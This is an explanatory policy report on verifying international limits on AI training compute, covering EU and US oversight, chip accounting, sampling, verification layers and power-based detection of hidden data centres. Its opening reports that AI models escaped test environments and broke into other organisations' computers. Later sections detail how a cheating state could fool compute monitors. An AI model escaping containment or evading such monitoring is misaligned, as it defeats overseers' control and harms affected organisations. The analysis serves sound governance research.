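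More serious questions followed that autumn, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' computers. Companies have to report such incidents. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November that her staff lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies themselves sometimes don't know what their AI agents are doing. The Commission may open formal investigations into both companies in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*.

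Some lawyers argue that the act doesn't cover models that are still in testing. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replies that the rules won't apply during testing itself, but will if a model gets out and affects the EU market. This approach may suit product regulation, but it would leave a large gap in an agreement that caps training, because a state could train its most dangerous model and never sell it. The act also exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

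The AI Office may also have too few people to use its powers fully. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

### Disclosing how much research AI does

The EU form describes finished models. It collects little information on how quickly a company's research is speeding up, which State A would need to know to lower a cap at the right rate. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed that companies disclose this. It was responding to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI development.

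The institute's list of metrics is long. Among other things, companies would report:

- how much computation they spend on experiments designed by AI and by people
- how large and difficult the tasks they delegate to AI are, and how often a person reviews the work
- how their research staff and their use of AI in research are changing
- how far their best internal model is ahead of their best public one
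- how they divide computation between types of training, other research and serving customers
- how much of their progress comes from better algorithms, better data and more computation.

The institute wants most of this to be public, with some particularly sensitive items going only to the government. It doesn't want a law that compels companies to publish the metrics. It would limit legal mandates to risk management for automated research, incidents, whistleblower protections and the behaviour companies train their models to follow. Even those mandates would go beyond current American law. California and New York require leading developers to publish safety frameworks, but the institute says neither state's law would have required OpenAI to disclose its models' break-ins.

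The institute thinks the sensitivity is manageable for two reasons. The first is that most leading companies in the United States and China probably already understand the general technical trends, so publishing them wouldn't change who is ahead. Companies also used to publish this kind of information. OpenAI described GPT-3's design, training and data in detail in 2020, and Google published its findings on how performance grows with computation and data in 2022. The second is that the public interest in knowing how far a company has automated its research outweighs the company's commercial interest in secrecy.

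The first reason is fairly convincing for industry averages. It is weaker for an individual company's figures, and the institute makes an exception for breakthroughs that foreign companies lack. Those breakthroughs may weaken a cap the most. If one company has found a way to train the same model with a third of the computation, an industry average could hide it. The second reason is that Americans should accept the commercial cost of disclosure for the sake of better policy. State B would have no such reason to accept a loss to inform State A.

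Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) makes a competing proposal, which would require developers to give the federal government confidential quarterly reports on automated research, built around metrics that auditors can check. Developers would also have to report any material change within four business days. Mandatory reporting would suit a regulator better, because companies that report voluntarily can stop when the numbers become embarrassing. Public reporting, however, would let outside researchers find mistakes that a small government office might miss.

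### The White House accord

The Trump administration chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026 the president and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It describes internal controls to keep models behaving as intended. Outside auditors would check that the controls work and that models don't hack into other systems. Trump called it "morally binding".

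The signatories of Trump's voluntary AI safety pact say only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits, as a former official who negotiated national security agreements with companies points out in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. They use "will" only at the end, where they promise to meet regularly to set standards. The agreements the official negotiated, which dealt with foreign investment, had to be verifiable and enforceable by law. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), the pact mentions no penalties, and companies can apparently choose their own auditors and keep the findings to themselves. An audit could still improve a company's security, but the government wouldn't necessarily learn anything from it, and a foreign government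 would learn even less.

### General powers at home, listed rights abroad

A legislature can give a regulator a general power and let it decide later what to ask. The Commission didn't need a new law to question OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that nobody had foreseen when the AI Act passed. American officials have other statutes besides the Defense Production Act. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock et al., 2024) suggests export controls, emergency economic powers, conditions on federal funding and consumer protection law. These laws apply whether or not a company consents, though it can dispute the scope of a request in court.

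A treaty body has only the rights that the parties grant it, which is why the IAEA needed the Additional Protocol to get reports on centrifuge factories. If the agreement between A and B lists only chip counts and training totals, A's inspectors can't demand test results when a new risk appears. B would have to agree to an amendment, unless the original agreement included a procedure for adding items.

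Enforcement also differs between domestic laws and international agreements. The Institute for Progress thinks limits on automated research might be enforceable within the United States without new technology, because companies fear legal action. It expects a reliable international agreement today to need much more intrusive measures, such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. A domestic regulator can fine a company for lying, but A has no comparable power over B, and B's regulator might help hide a run its own government had ordered.

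A and B could still use their domestic laws to collect detailed data from their own companies, and pass on only the figures that the treaty lists. *Article 78* of the AI Act allows similar sharing with foreign regulators but doesn't require it. A treaty would have to require sharing and limit what the recipient could do with the data.

The figures might not need to be very precise. If the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP and companies always round down, the order of magnitude that national authorities see on the EU form would distinguish lawful runs from banned ones, except for a run of exactly 10²⁴ FLOP. To expose split runs, B would also have to report which earlier model each run started from. The EU form already has a line for that, but it covers only earlier models that someone has put on the market.

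## Monitoring only chips and computation

If an order-of-magnitude estimate is enough to check a cap, A may not need to see B's research. Supporters of narrow monitoring want A to check a few precise claims about how B used its chips, by methods that reveal nothing else.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) explains why it would account for computation rather than electricity, algorithms or data. Almost every industry uses electricity, so accounting for all of it would bring monitors into places that have nothing to do with AI. Algorithms and data take up so little space that a state could hide them almost anywhere. Frontier AI needs thousands of specialised chips, which are harder to hide and have fewer other uses.

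Counting computation doesn't measure how much more B can do with each FLOP as algorithms improve. Baker and colleagues accept this limitation. They doubt that any agreement could hold back a given capability forever, and see verification mainly as a way to give governments time to prepare defences.

### One claim about one cluster

Suppose B declares a data centre with 4,000 H100s and claims that it ran no training above 10²⁴ FLOP there in the past 90 days. The computation a cluster can do is

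FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

where utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips actually reach. At 40 percent, B's cluster could have done 4,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is twelve times the cap, so a count of the chips doesn't support the claim. At a site with 100 H100s, it would. Even at full speed for 90 days they couldn't reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and A would only have to ask whether they had continued a run from somewhere else.

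The larger site is easier to analyze in chip-days. One H100 at 40 percent utilization performs 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so a banned run takes about 29,000 chip-days. B has to explain 360,000 chip-days. If A can account for all but 8 percent of them, the rest are too few for a banned run.

| Term | What A has to observe | How B could mislead A |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Serial numbers, seals on the racks, cameras at the doors | Bring in undeclared chips after the count |
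| Peak speed | The type of chip and the number format of each job | Declare a precise format and use a faster, coarser one |
| Utilisation | Power, network traffic, or a repeat of the same job | Claim that an efficient job ran inefficiently |
| Time | Tamper-evident records without gaps | Report working chips as idle or broken |

*What A needs in order to trust each term.*

A chip's peak speed depends on how precisely it stores numbers. Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, ranges from 19.5 trillion operations a second in a precise format to 624 trillion in a coarse one that uses only whole numbers. A cap should therefore count whole-number operations too, as Biden's executive order did. If B secretly used a format twice as fast as the one it declared, a banned run would need only 4 percent of B's chip-days.

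Utilisation is the hardest term to check. According to Baker and colleagues, it can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the job, the hardware and the programmers. Metering power gives an unreliable estimate of it. Every operation uses some energy, but the meter shows only the total, and B can change how much each operation uses, for example by switching formats.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements on A100s to calculate how much computation a cheater could hide this way. In the worst case, a power reading alone couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of what the machine could do in its declared format. (The figure can exceed 100 percent because the hidden work may use a faster format.) The 116 percent is an upper bound, but a schedule designed to evade the meter did hide at least 41 percent. With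 every restriction the researchers considered, such as letting the verifier repeat the declared work under the same conditions, the bound fell to 5.9 percent. If that share held for B's 4,000 H100s, the hidden work could still reach 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly twice the cap.

### Repeating a sample of the work

A can learn more by repeating some of B's jobs. During training, a developer regularly saves the state of the model in a file called a checkpoint. A trusted computer can start from one checkpoint, use B's code and data to repeat the training up to the next, and compare its result with B's. For a chatbot, it can give the same model the same question and compare the answers.

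If a fraction f of B's declared chip-days is false, the chance that n random samples are all genuine is (1 − f)ⁿ. If f is 8 percent, 36 samples have a 95 percent chance of including at least one false one. For a cluster of 100,000 H100s over a year, a banned run would be 0.08 percent of the total, and A would need about 3,800 samples for the same chance. If each sample is one chip-day, A has to rerun about one chip-day in 10,000 in both cases. Sampling therefore remains practical as clusters grow, while a fixed percentage error in a power estimate hides more and more computation.

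This calculation assumes that a repeat always exposes a false record. Baker and colleagues list several ways to prevent that:

- **Joining records.** B presents pieces of different training runs as one run. The only discrepancies are at the joins, which random samples will probably miss, so A needs some cheap test of every segment.
- **Claiming the same work twice.** B runs a job once and reports it several times, leaving the remaining chip-days free for hidden work. A would have to look for near-duplicates and limit how many it accepts.
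- **Padding.** B submits code that contains useless steps but skips them when it runs the job itself. The repeat gives the right answer, and A overestimates how long the original took.
- **Copying the answer.** B's supposed training code doesn't train anything. It reads the finished model out of a file disguised as data.

There are countermeasures. For instance, a model partly memorises its most recent training data, so A can test whether each checkpoint remembers the right data. But researchers have tested these defences in only a few experiments, and Baker and colleagues call the approach heuristic, so it may be vulnerable to attacks that nobody has thought of.

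Even when B has reported a computation honestly, repeating it may not give exactly the same result, because some AI computations vary slightly from one run to the next on the same hardware. When B reports that chips were idle, there is no computation to repeat, so A needs independent evidence that they were idle.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues break verification into four questions, which are whether the declared jobs ran as declared, whether they followed the rules, whether the known data centres did anything else, and whether there are hidden data centres. The claim about B's cluster involves only the first three, and finding hidden data centres is a separate task. Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of checks, any one of which could in principle be enough to answer all four questions.

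| Layer | What A receives | What B keeps | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed results of agreed tests | Model, data and code | On sale, but probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared jobs | The recorded traffic | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power and other sensors, with repeated samples | Whether the declared jobs explain the chips' activity | Model, data and code | Technical problems unsolved |
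| Whistleblower programmes | Reports of suspected breaches | Other secrets, if staff keep to the agreed subject | Could start soon, reliability unclear |
| Interviews with staff | Answers to agreed questions | Other secrets, if staff keep to the questions | Could start soon, reliability unclear |
| National intelligence | Whatever A's agencies can find | Whatever B can protect | In use already, reliability unclear |

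*The six layers that Baker and colleagues propose. The first three rows describe the layers as they should work once developed.*

The layer inside the chip depends on "secure boot", which stops the chip from starting with unapproved system software. Approved software could make the chip sign a record of every job. A related feature, Confidential Computing, runs an agreed program on encrypted data and hides the data even from the computer's owner. A could then test B's model without seeing it, and B could check in advance that the program would release only the test's result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

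These features would give A the most direct view of what the chips did, but B owns the chips and could take as long as it liked to attack them. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in such technology from Intel and AMD. Manufacturers generally can't fix a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

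Network taps and sensors avoid some of this because A and B can add them to existing data centres and agree on the design. A tap records data passing between chips, but in current systems some of the hardware that carries this data is in the same package as the chip, where a tap can't reach it. Taps farther out record less of the data. To keep margins of error small, a large agreement might need a sensor or tap for every chip, which means making and installing millions of them.

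The layers that rely on people need the least new technology. Papers on large models list many contributors: 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Keeping that many people quiet is hard, but a government could hide a run by giving it to a small, closely watched team, and AI systems are taking over more of the work. National intelligence is also hard to limit to chips and computation, because B can't hold A's spies to a list of agreed questions.

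All of this applies to large-scale computation, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A and B's cap is a quarter of that, so they would need more precise methods or a higher cap.

### China's questions about the H20

Suspected monitoring features in chips can cause a dispute even if nobody has shown that they exist. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export controls. The regulator pointed out that US lawmakers wanted tracking features in exported chips, and said American AI experts had said that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It asked Nvidia to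 explain the risks and provide documents, but published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they had no kill switches or spyware either. He opposed adding any, because hackers and hostile governments could use them too.

A chip's location is among the least revealing things a monitor could ask for, since it reveals nothing about the model or the code, and A would need it to check B's chip count. But Chinese officials were objecting to features that one country might impose on another's computers, not to a device that both had designed and inspected. They may also have wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. So although the dispute doesn't show that China would reject all chip monitoring, it suggests that a state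 will be suspicious of monitoring features in a rival's chips, particularly if they can also switch the chips off. Some of the strongest on-chip designs would do this by blocking jobs that break the rules.

### A data centre that both sides trust

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues outline a scheme, developed at Oxford, in which simple, single-purpose devices would record evidence in each data centre. A separate data centre, which both states had inspected and trusted, would check that evidence without revealing the monitored state's secrets. The researchers assume that training can spread across many small sites, that algorithms will improve quickly, and that an agreement may have to cover computers used by armed forces and intelligence agencies. These are difficult conditions, so a scheme that works under them should also work under easier ones.

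*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a similar arrangement built around network taps. In A and B's case, it could work as follows:

1. Taps in B's data centre copy some of the traffic between chips. B stores the copies.
2. A receives a cryptographic fingerprint of each record. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the contents, but B can't change the record without changing the fingerprint.
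3. A chooses records at random.
4. B takes these records, with the code, data and checkpoints they refer to, to the shared data centre, which has no connection to the outside.
5. Computers there check the records against the fingerprints, repeat the work and release a short result.

B has to commit to its records before A chooses which ones to inspect, so B can't prepare a good set for the inspection. A gets the fingerprints and the result, but never the model, data or code. These do leave B's building, however, if the shared centre is elsewhere. If the centre were on neutral ground in a third country, an option Harack and colleagues discuss, B might have to send parts of its best model abroad.

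Baker and colleagues explain how two rivals, A and B, could share such a building. A supplies the computers and guards them, so it knows the results are genuine. B controls the room around them. It can block cables and radio signals, watch the operators and their screens, and make sure nobody leaves with a storage device. A large amount of data can enter, but only a few words come out. B still runs some risk, such as someone bribing a guard, but it runs the same risk in its own data centres.

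Cryptography might eventually make the building unnecessary. Lawfare explains that one party can run agreed code on private data and show only the result, in a form that lets the other party confirm that the right code and data were used. Zero-knowledge proofs work this way, and the system overview treats them as a fallback to use if they mature.

Harack and colleagues rate rules about data-centre computation as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. That effort has barely started. Baker and colleagues wrote that most of the research problems they listed were receiving little or no work in early 2025. They knew of only $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one of the main designs.

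### From policy goals to claims

A and B also have to turn what they want into something that a device or an inspector can check. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, considers how to do this for the two leading AI powers. It discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches to checking claims, and presents them as complementary.

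All three kinds of method could help check the data-centre claim. Inspectors who count chips and question staff provide oversight. A repeated sample or a cryptographic proof can show that a job ran as declared. Taps, sensors and a shared data centre are infrastructure, and without them A couldn't tell whether B had given it all the records. Shih and colleagues say that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing, and that researchers should work with governments and industry to find arrangements both countries could accept.

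How much the checks expose depends on the claim being checked. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives two examples of claims. One is that a data centre is running a specific model that has passed certain tests, and the other is that a training run is using agreed code and data. To check a FLOP limit, A needs totals and enough evidence to trust them. Checking the claim about tests requires running them on B's model, and checking the claim about code requires both sides to agree on what the code may do. Amodo is building verification tools and wants companies and governments to say which claims matter most, because some tools work for only one claim.

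The easiest claim to check, that a state has stayed within compute limits, may not be the most important. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an ideal agreement might let states develop dangerous AI only after international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. They use compute thresholds instead because AI safety is still too poorly understood for them to say much about such a rule.

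### What narrow answers still reveal

All these designs are meant to release an answer and keep everything else private. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that the answers can reveal more than they seem to. Daley considers an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance and let monitors follow them. Even if each report contains only a total, a series of reports may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of which chips are working and which have failed may reveal how reliable a country's computing is.

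Suppose A receives a weekly total of the chip-days that B's cluster spent on training. For six weeks the totals are 1,000, 1,000, 7,000, 7,000, 7,000 and 1,000. B has kept to the cap, but A can see that B used about 1,000 chips for a three-week run of roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP. If B releases a model two months later, A can also estimate how long B takes to release a model after training it. A could learn more from satellite images, job advertisements and research papers. A can also store the figures, so B has to worry about what future AI systems will infer from them.

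Coe and Vaynman model this problem, and *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that better monitoring technology doesn't always make it easier to solve. Daley adds a feedback loop. B fears what A will infer and hands over less, which leaves A's officials less certain. Opponents of the agreement in A's capital use that uncertainty to demand more access, which makes B more afraid.

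Daley asks designers for what he calls filterability, which means that both the technology and the rules of the institution running the checks must separate the answer about compliance from all other information. B must also be able to verify what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on their promise to ignore its secrets. He wants a technical body to specify what each method can reveal, limit how long anyone may keep the data, and test what A could learn by asking many questions and combining the answers with other sources.

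Designers can meet parts of this test now. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for proving that a commercial AI service gave a genuine answer, lists everything a customer may learn. The list includes the length of the model's hidden reasoning, which companies already reveal by charging for it. It excludes any running count of requests, which a customer could use to estimate how busy the service was. The proofs also come in a fixed-size container, so customers can't learn anything from their length.

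The same approach would help A and B. Weekly totals reveal B's schedule because they rise and fall with lawful work. A daily yes or no on whether B stayed under the cap would not reveal it, if the system sent the answer in the same form whether the cluster was busy or idle. Sending one fingerprint every hour, rather than one for each job, would keep A from learning how many jobs B ran. B could read every message before it left. To test the system, a team could try to reconstruct a laboratory's schedule from a year of these messages and public information.

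Reporting less often would also reveal less, but it would delay detection. At 40 percent utilisation, B's 4,000 H100s could pass the cap in about a week, so a quarterly report could come almost three months too late. Daley says a system that detects a banned run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". Frequent answers that don't vary with lawful work would avoid most of this trade-off.

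The filters can't control what A's intelligence agencies learn from other sources, and Daley accepts that some leakage is unavoidable. He also says it is still unproven that monitoring of frontier computing can be made filterable against a hostile state. He mentions research that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but a whole agreement would be much harder to test.

If a check gives an unclear result, Baker and colleagues suggest that A could ask for an explanation, then investigate, then demand more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown. Suppose the comparison in the shared data centre wrongly fails one honest sample in 1,000, perhaps because of random variation in the hardware. With 36 samples a quarter, B's 4,000-chip cluster would have a false alarm about once every seven years. A cluster of 100,000 chips, with 3,800 samples a year, would have nearly four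 a year. Each time, A would have to let the failure pass or ask to see work that the system was supposed to keep private.

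## Using energy data to find undeclared data centres

A could check B's declared data centre perfectly and still miss a larger model that B is training somewhere else. A can't search for such a site with devices that B has agreed to install, but a large cluster needs electricity, and its chips turn nearly all of it into heat, which the building must remove. Using electricity is lawful everywhere, so A would be searching records of legal activity for signs of missing chips.

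Energy figures from known sites don't help find undeclared ones. The EU's form covers models that developers have already reported, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a power meter that detects training only at a site where someone has installed it.

### From chips to megawatts

An H100 uses up to 700 watts. The server around it also contains ordinary processors, memory and fans, and a standard eight-chip server can draw 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or 1,275 watts per H100. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which sets out how that research group estimates the size of data centres, adds 14 percent for other computing equipment. To cover cooling and other overheads, it then multiplies by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for everyone else. With the higher figure, the total per chip is

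1,275 W × 1.14 × 1.4 ≈ 2,035 W

or nearly three times what the chip uses by itself.

| H100s | Chips alone | Whole site at full load | Similar consumer | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11 kW | 33 kW | 27 American homes | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 0.7 MW | 2 MW | A large hospital | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 20 MW | A town of 17,000 homes | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 200 MW | A quarter of San Diego | 7 hours |

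*Assumes 1.2 kW for an average home and 40 percent utilisation of the chips. One megawatt (MW) is 1,000 kW.*

These are high estimates, because servers seldom draw their maximum power. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, allow only about 1 kW per H100. Nvidia's newer GB200 systems need little more than half the power for the same computing capacity, so a search with a fixed megawatt threshold will miss larger and larger clusters as chips improve.

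The second row of the table shows the hardest case for A, because a cluster that could break the cap in a month would use no more electricity than a hospital. If B were willing to wait a year, it would need only about 80 H100s and 160 kW, which is less than many supermarkets use.

### What outsiders can see

The largest sites need so much power that they are very hard to miss. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 MW for computing equipment alone. Colossus 2 has 946 MW, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 MW. By comparison, the whole city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

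Epoch's researchers have no authority to demand records, so their work shows roughly what A could learn without B's help. They start from news reports and company announcements, then look in satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation.

| Source | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connections and permits | How much power a site could draw, sometimes before the chips arrive | What the power is for, and whether the owner has changed plans |
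| Utility records | How much power a site used, and whether the load was steady day and night | Which machines used it, and anything the site generated for itself |
| Satellite and aerial images | Construction, cooling equipment, substations and power lines | What is inside, especially in small buildings |
| Thermal images | Whether a site is running | Whether the chips are training a model or answering customers |
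| Equipment purchases | Who bought chips, servers or chillers | Where the equipment is now |

*What each source can tell a monitor about a suspected data centre.*

Combining sources makes the estimates much better. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, and found almost exactly the same figure in a permit. For Abilene, it had six estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building. But when Epoch mistook the cooling equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for another type, it got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, although each can house tens of thousands of AI chips.

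As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. The database concentrates on sites of about 100 MW or more, most of them in the United States, where companies publicise their projects and local governments publish permits. A would find it harder to search a country where neither happens, although A's intelligence agencies have better equipment than Epoch.

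### How small a site can monitors find?

Scher and colleagues rate how useful different methods are for finding chip clusters of different sizes. For one state checking another, they rate both satellite images and power monitoring as very useful at 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. At 1,000, satellite images are only somewhat useful and power monitoring is not listed. Neither method helps at 100 or 16. Their draft treaty would ban any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, so for most of the sizes the ban covers, they have to rely on sales records, inspections and informants.

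Koopmanschap and Barten give about the same limit for satellites, 10 MW, and explain it by the cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs large cooling towers or chillers but can fit into a building of 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one beside a small building looks odd. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hotel, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

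Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a test in which a program that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. Four is a tiny sample, and they acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. They warn that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out if a state is actively hiding it.

This limit is far too high for A and B's cap, since 10,000 H100s could perform thirty times the computation the cap allows in 90 days. Power data could support a much higher cap, or one that other methods also check.

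### False positives

Most sites that draw tens of megawatts and resemble data centres are industrial. Aluminium smelters, paper mills, chip factories and chemical plants all run day and night. So do cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 of these in the country, some using as much as 500 MW. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors visit every site with unusually high power use, including smelters and desalination plants, to make sure nobody has converted it into a data centre. This is feasible because such sites are few and inspectors can recognise racks of chips immediately.

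A search for sites that draw 1 or 2 MW also turns up hospitals, hotels, cold stores and supermarkets, and lowering the threshold to 33 kW adds shops, farms and homes. Modern American houses commonly have a 48 kW connection, which is enough to run 16 H100s.

Suppose B has a million customers with steady loads of around 33 kW, and ten of them have undeclared clusters. A screening program that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others would produce about 10,000 false alarms, or more than 1,000 for every cluster it finds. B might have only 2,000 customers with loads around 20 MW. Even a program that wrongly flagged 10 percent of them would give inspectors only 200 extra sites to visit.

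An American utility has already tried something similar with homes. Sacramento's public electricity company searched its customers' records for signs of cannabis growing for more than a decade, according to EFF, a digital-rights group that represented opponents of the programme in court. Police asked the company several times a year to search the records of all 650,000 customers for heavy users and suspicious hourly patterns. The company gave police more than 33,000 tips. EFF also reported that the company's own analysts admitted that high use can have innocent causes. A California judge ordered an end to the programme because it broke a state law on the privacy of electricity data. The judge ruled that searching everyone's records without evidence of any particular crime was not an investigation, but dismissed a separate claim under the state constitution.

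### When power data becomes a search

The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. A treaty couldn't remove that protection, because the Constitution prevails over treaties in American law. Two federal cases suggest how the amendment would apply to a search for chips.

In the first case, federal agents suspected that Danny Kyllo was growing marijuana at home in Florence, Oregon. One night in January 1992, they pointed a thermal camera at the building from the street and saw that the garage roof and a side wall were unusually hot. They used the images, informants' tips and electricity bills to get a warrant, and found more than 100 plants. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that using the camera was itself a search. When the government uses a device "not in general public use" to learn details of a home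 that it could previously have discovered only by going inside, it normally needs a warrant.

The government argued that the camera had only recorded heat coming off the outside of the house. Justice Antonin Scalia replied for the majority that a powerful microphone likewise picks up only sound leaving a house. The government also said the images revealed nothing intimate. Scalia answered that every detail inside a home is intimate, and that such a camera might show when someone takes a nightly bath. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, thought the agents had only drawn conclusions from heat that anyone could detect, for instance by seeing where snow melted on the roof.

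The majority limited its reasoning to homes, and so treated the case as different from an earlier one in which the court had allowed the government to photograph a Dow Chemical plant from the air without a warrant. American monitors could therefore probably take thermal images of a smelter or warehouse without a warrant, but not of a house. The court didn't rule on the electricity bills. It left a lower court to decide whether the remaining evidence would have justified the warrant.

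The second case was about electricity records. Naperville, Illinois, owns its electricity company, which replaced residents' meters with smart meters that recorded their use every fifteen minutes. The city kept the readings for up to three years. Residents couldn't opt out, and a group of them sued. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that collecting these readings was a search. Appliances draw power in recognisable patterns, so the readings could show when people slept, ate or went out, and the court considered them at least as revealing as the heat from Kyllo's house.

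The city argued that residents had given up their privacy by choosing to buy electricity. The court replied that "a choice to share data imposed by fiat is no choice at all", but it found the search reasonable and allowed the programme to continue. It did so because the utility's staff collected the data with no plan to prosecute anyone, nobody entered a home, and city policy required a warrant or court order before police could see the data. The data also helped the utility to restore power after failures and to offer cheaper electricity when demand was low. The judges warned that they might decide differently if a city took readings more often or gave police easier access.

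A programme to find hidden chips would lose most of these advantages, because its purpose would be to catch violations and the utility would have to pass its data to investigators. Under a law like the Sanders bill, some of those violations would carry prison sentences. But the ruling may not last. Kerr (2018), in *Public Utility's Recording of Home Energy Consumption Every 15 Minutes*, points out that such readings count as a search only until smart meters come into general public use, and most American homes now have one.

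In 2011, however, another federal appeals court allowed police to obtain ordinary monthly meter readings from a utility without a warrant. Sixteen H100s running at full load would use about 24,000 kilowatt-hours a month, 27 times as much as an average home, so a monthly bill would be enough to reveal them in a house. The same total might be normal for a restaurant or dairy farm, so monitors would want hourly readings there to see whether the load ever fell. Even then, the readings for a row of freezers might look much like those for a rack of chips.

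### What else B's electricity would reveal

Scher and colleagues say that electricity data is generally less sensitive than other intelligence and therefore easier to share. This is true of a country's annual total, but records of each large customer's use are more sensitive. Making a tonne of aluminium takes about 14 megawatt-hours, so a smelter's monthly electricity use gives a good estimate of its output, some of which may go into military aircraft. Hourly readings could show when a naval base became busier. A map of which substation supplies which plant would help anyone planning to bomb or sabotage them.

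Analysts can also use data on a single site to learn about a country's whole AI industry. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November 2026 report on what a Huawei data centre in Horinger reveals about China's "compute gap".

B could offer much less than the full records. Its grid operator could give A a list of sites that use more than 10 MW around the clock, with monthly totals, and A could choose some to inspect under managed access. At a weapons plant, staff could cover the production line as long as inspectors could see that the building contained no racks of chips. The list would still reveal where B's largest factories are, but A has probably found most of them already by satellite.

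For smaller clusters, purchase records are more useful than energy data and expose fewer people. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips through the supply chain instead of relying on detecting secret data centres, partly because only a few companies make advanced chips. Scher and colleagues rate supply-chain tracking as very useful even for clusters of 16 chips, and suggest that foreign inspectors could check samples of the sales records rather than all of them. The records would show which ministries and companies had bought chips, but would not reveal households' daily routines.

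Such records are less reliable for chips that people bought before tracking began or smuggled afterwards. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips it had counted worldwide to the companies that owned them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million H100s in one place would need about 2 gigawatts, more than any data centre uses today. Split into groups of 1,000, they would appear in B's power data as a thousand customers, each using about as much power as a hospital.

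## The 2025 draft treaty to halt superintelligence: monitoring permitted training

The limit of 16 H100s comes from the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. The draft would cap training at 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as in A and B's agreement. It also sets out what the United States and China would have to show each other to enforce the cap, and much of that information is about training that the draft permits.

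### Training bands

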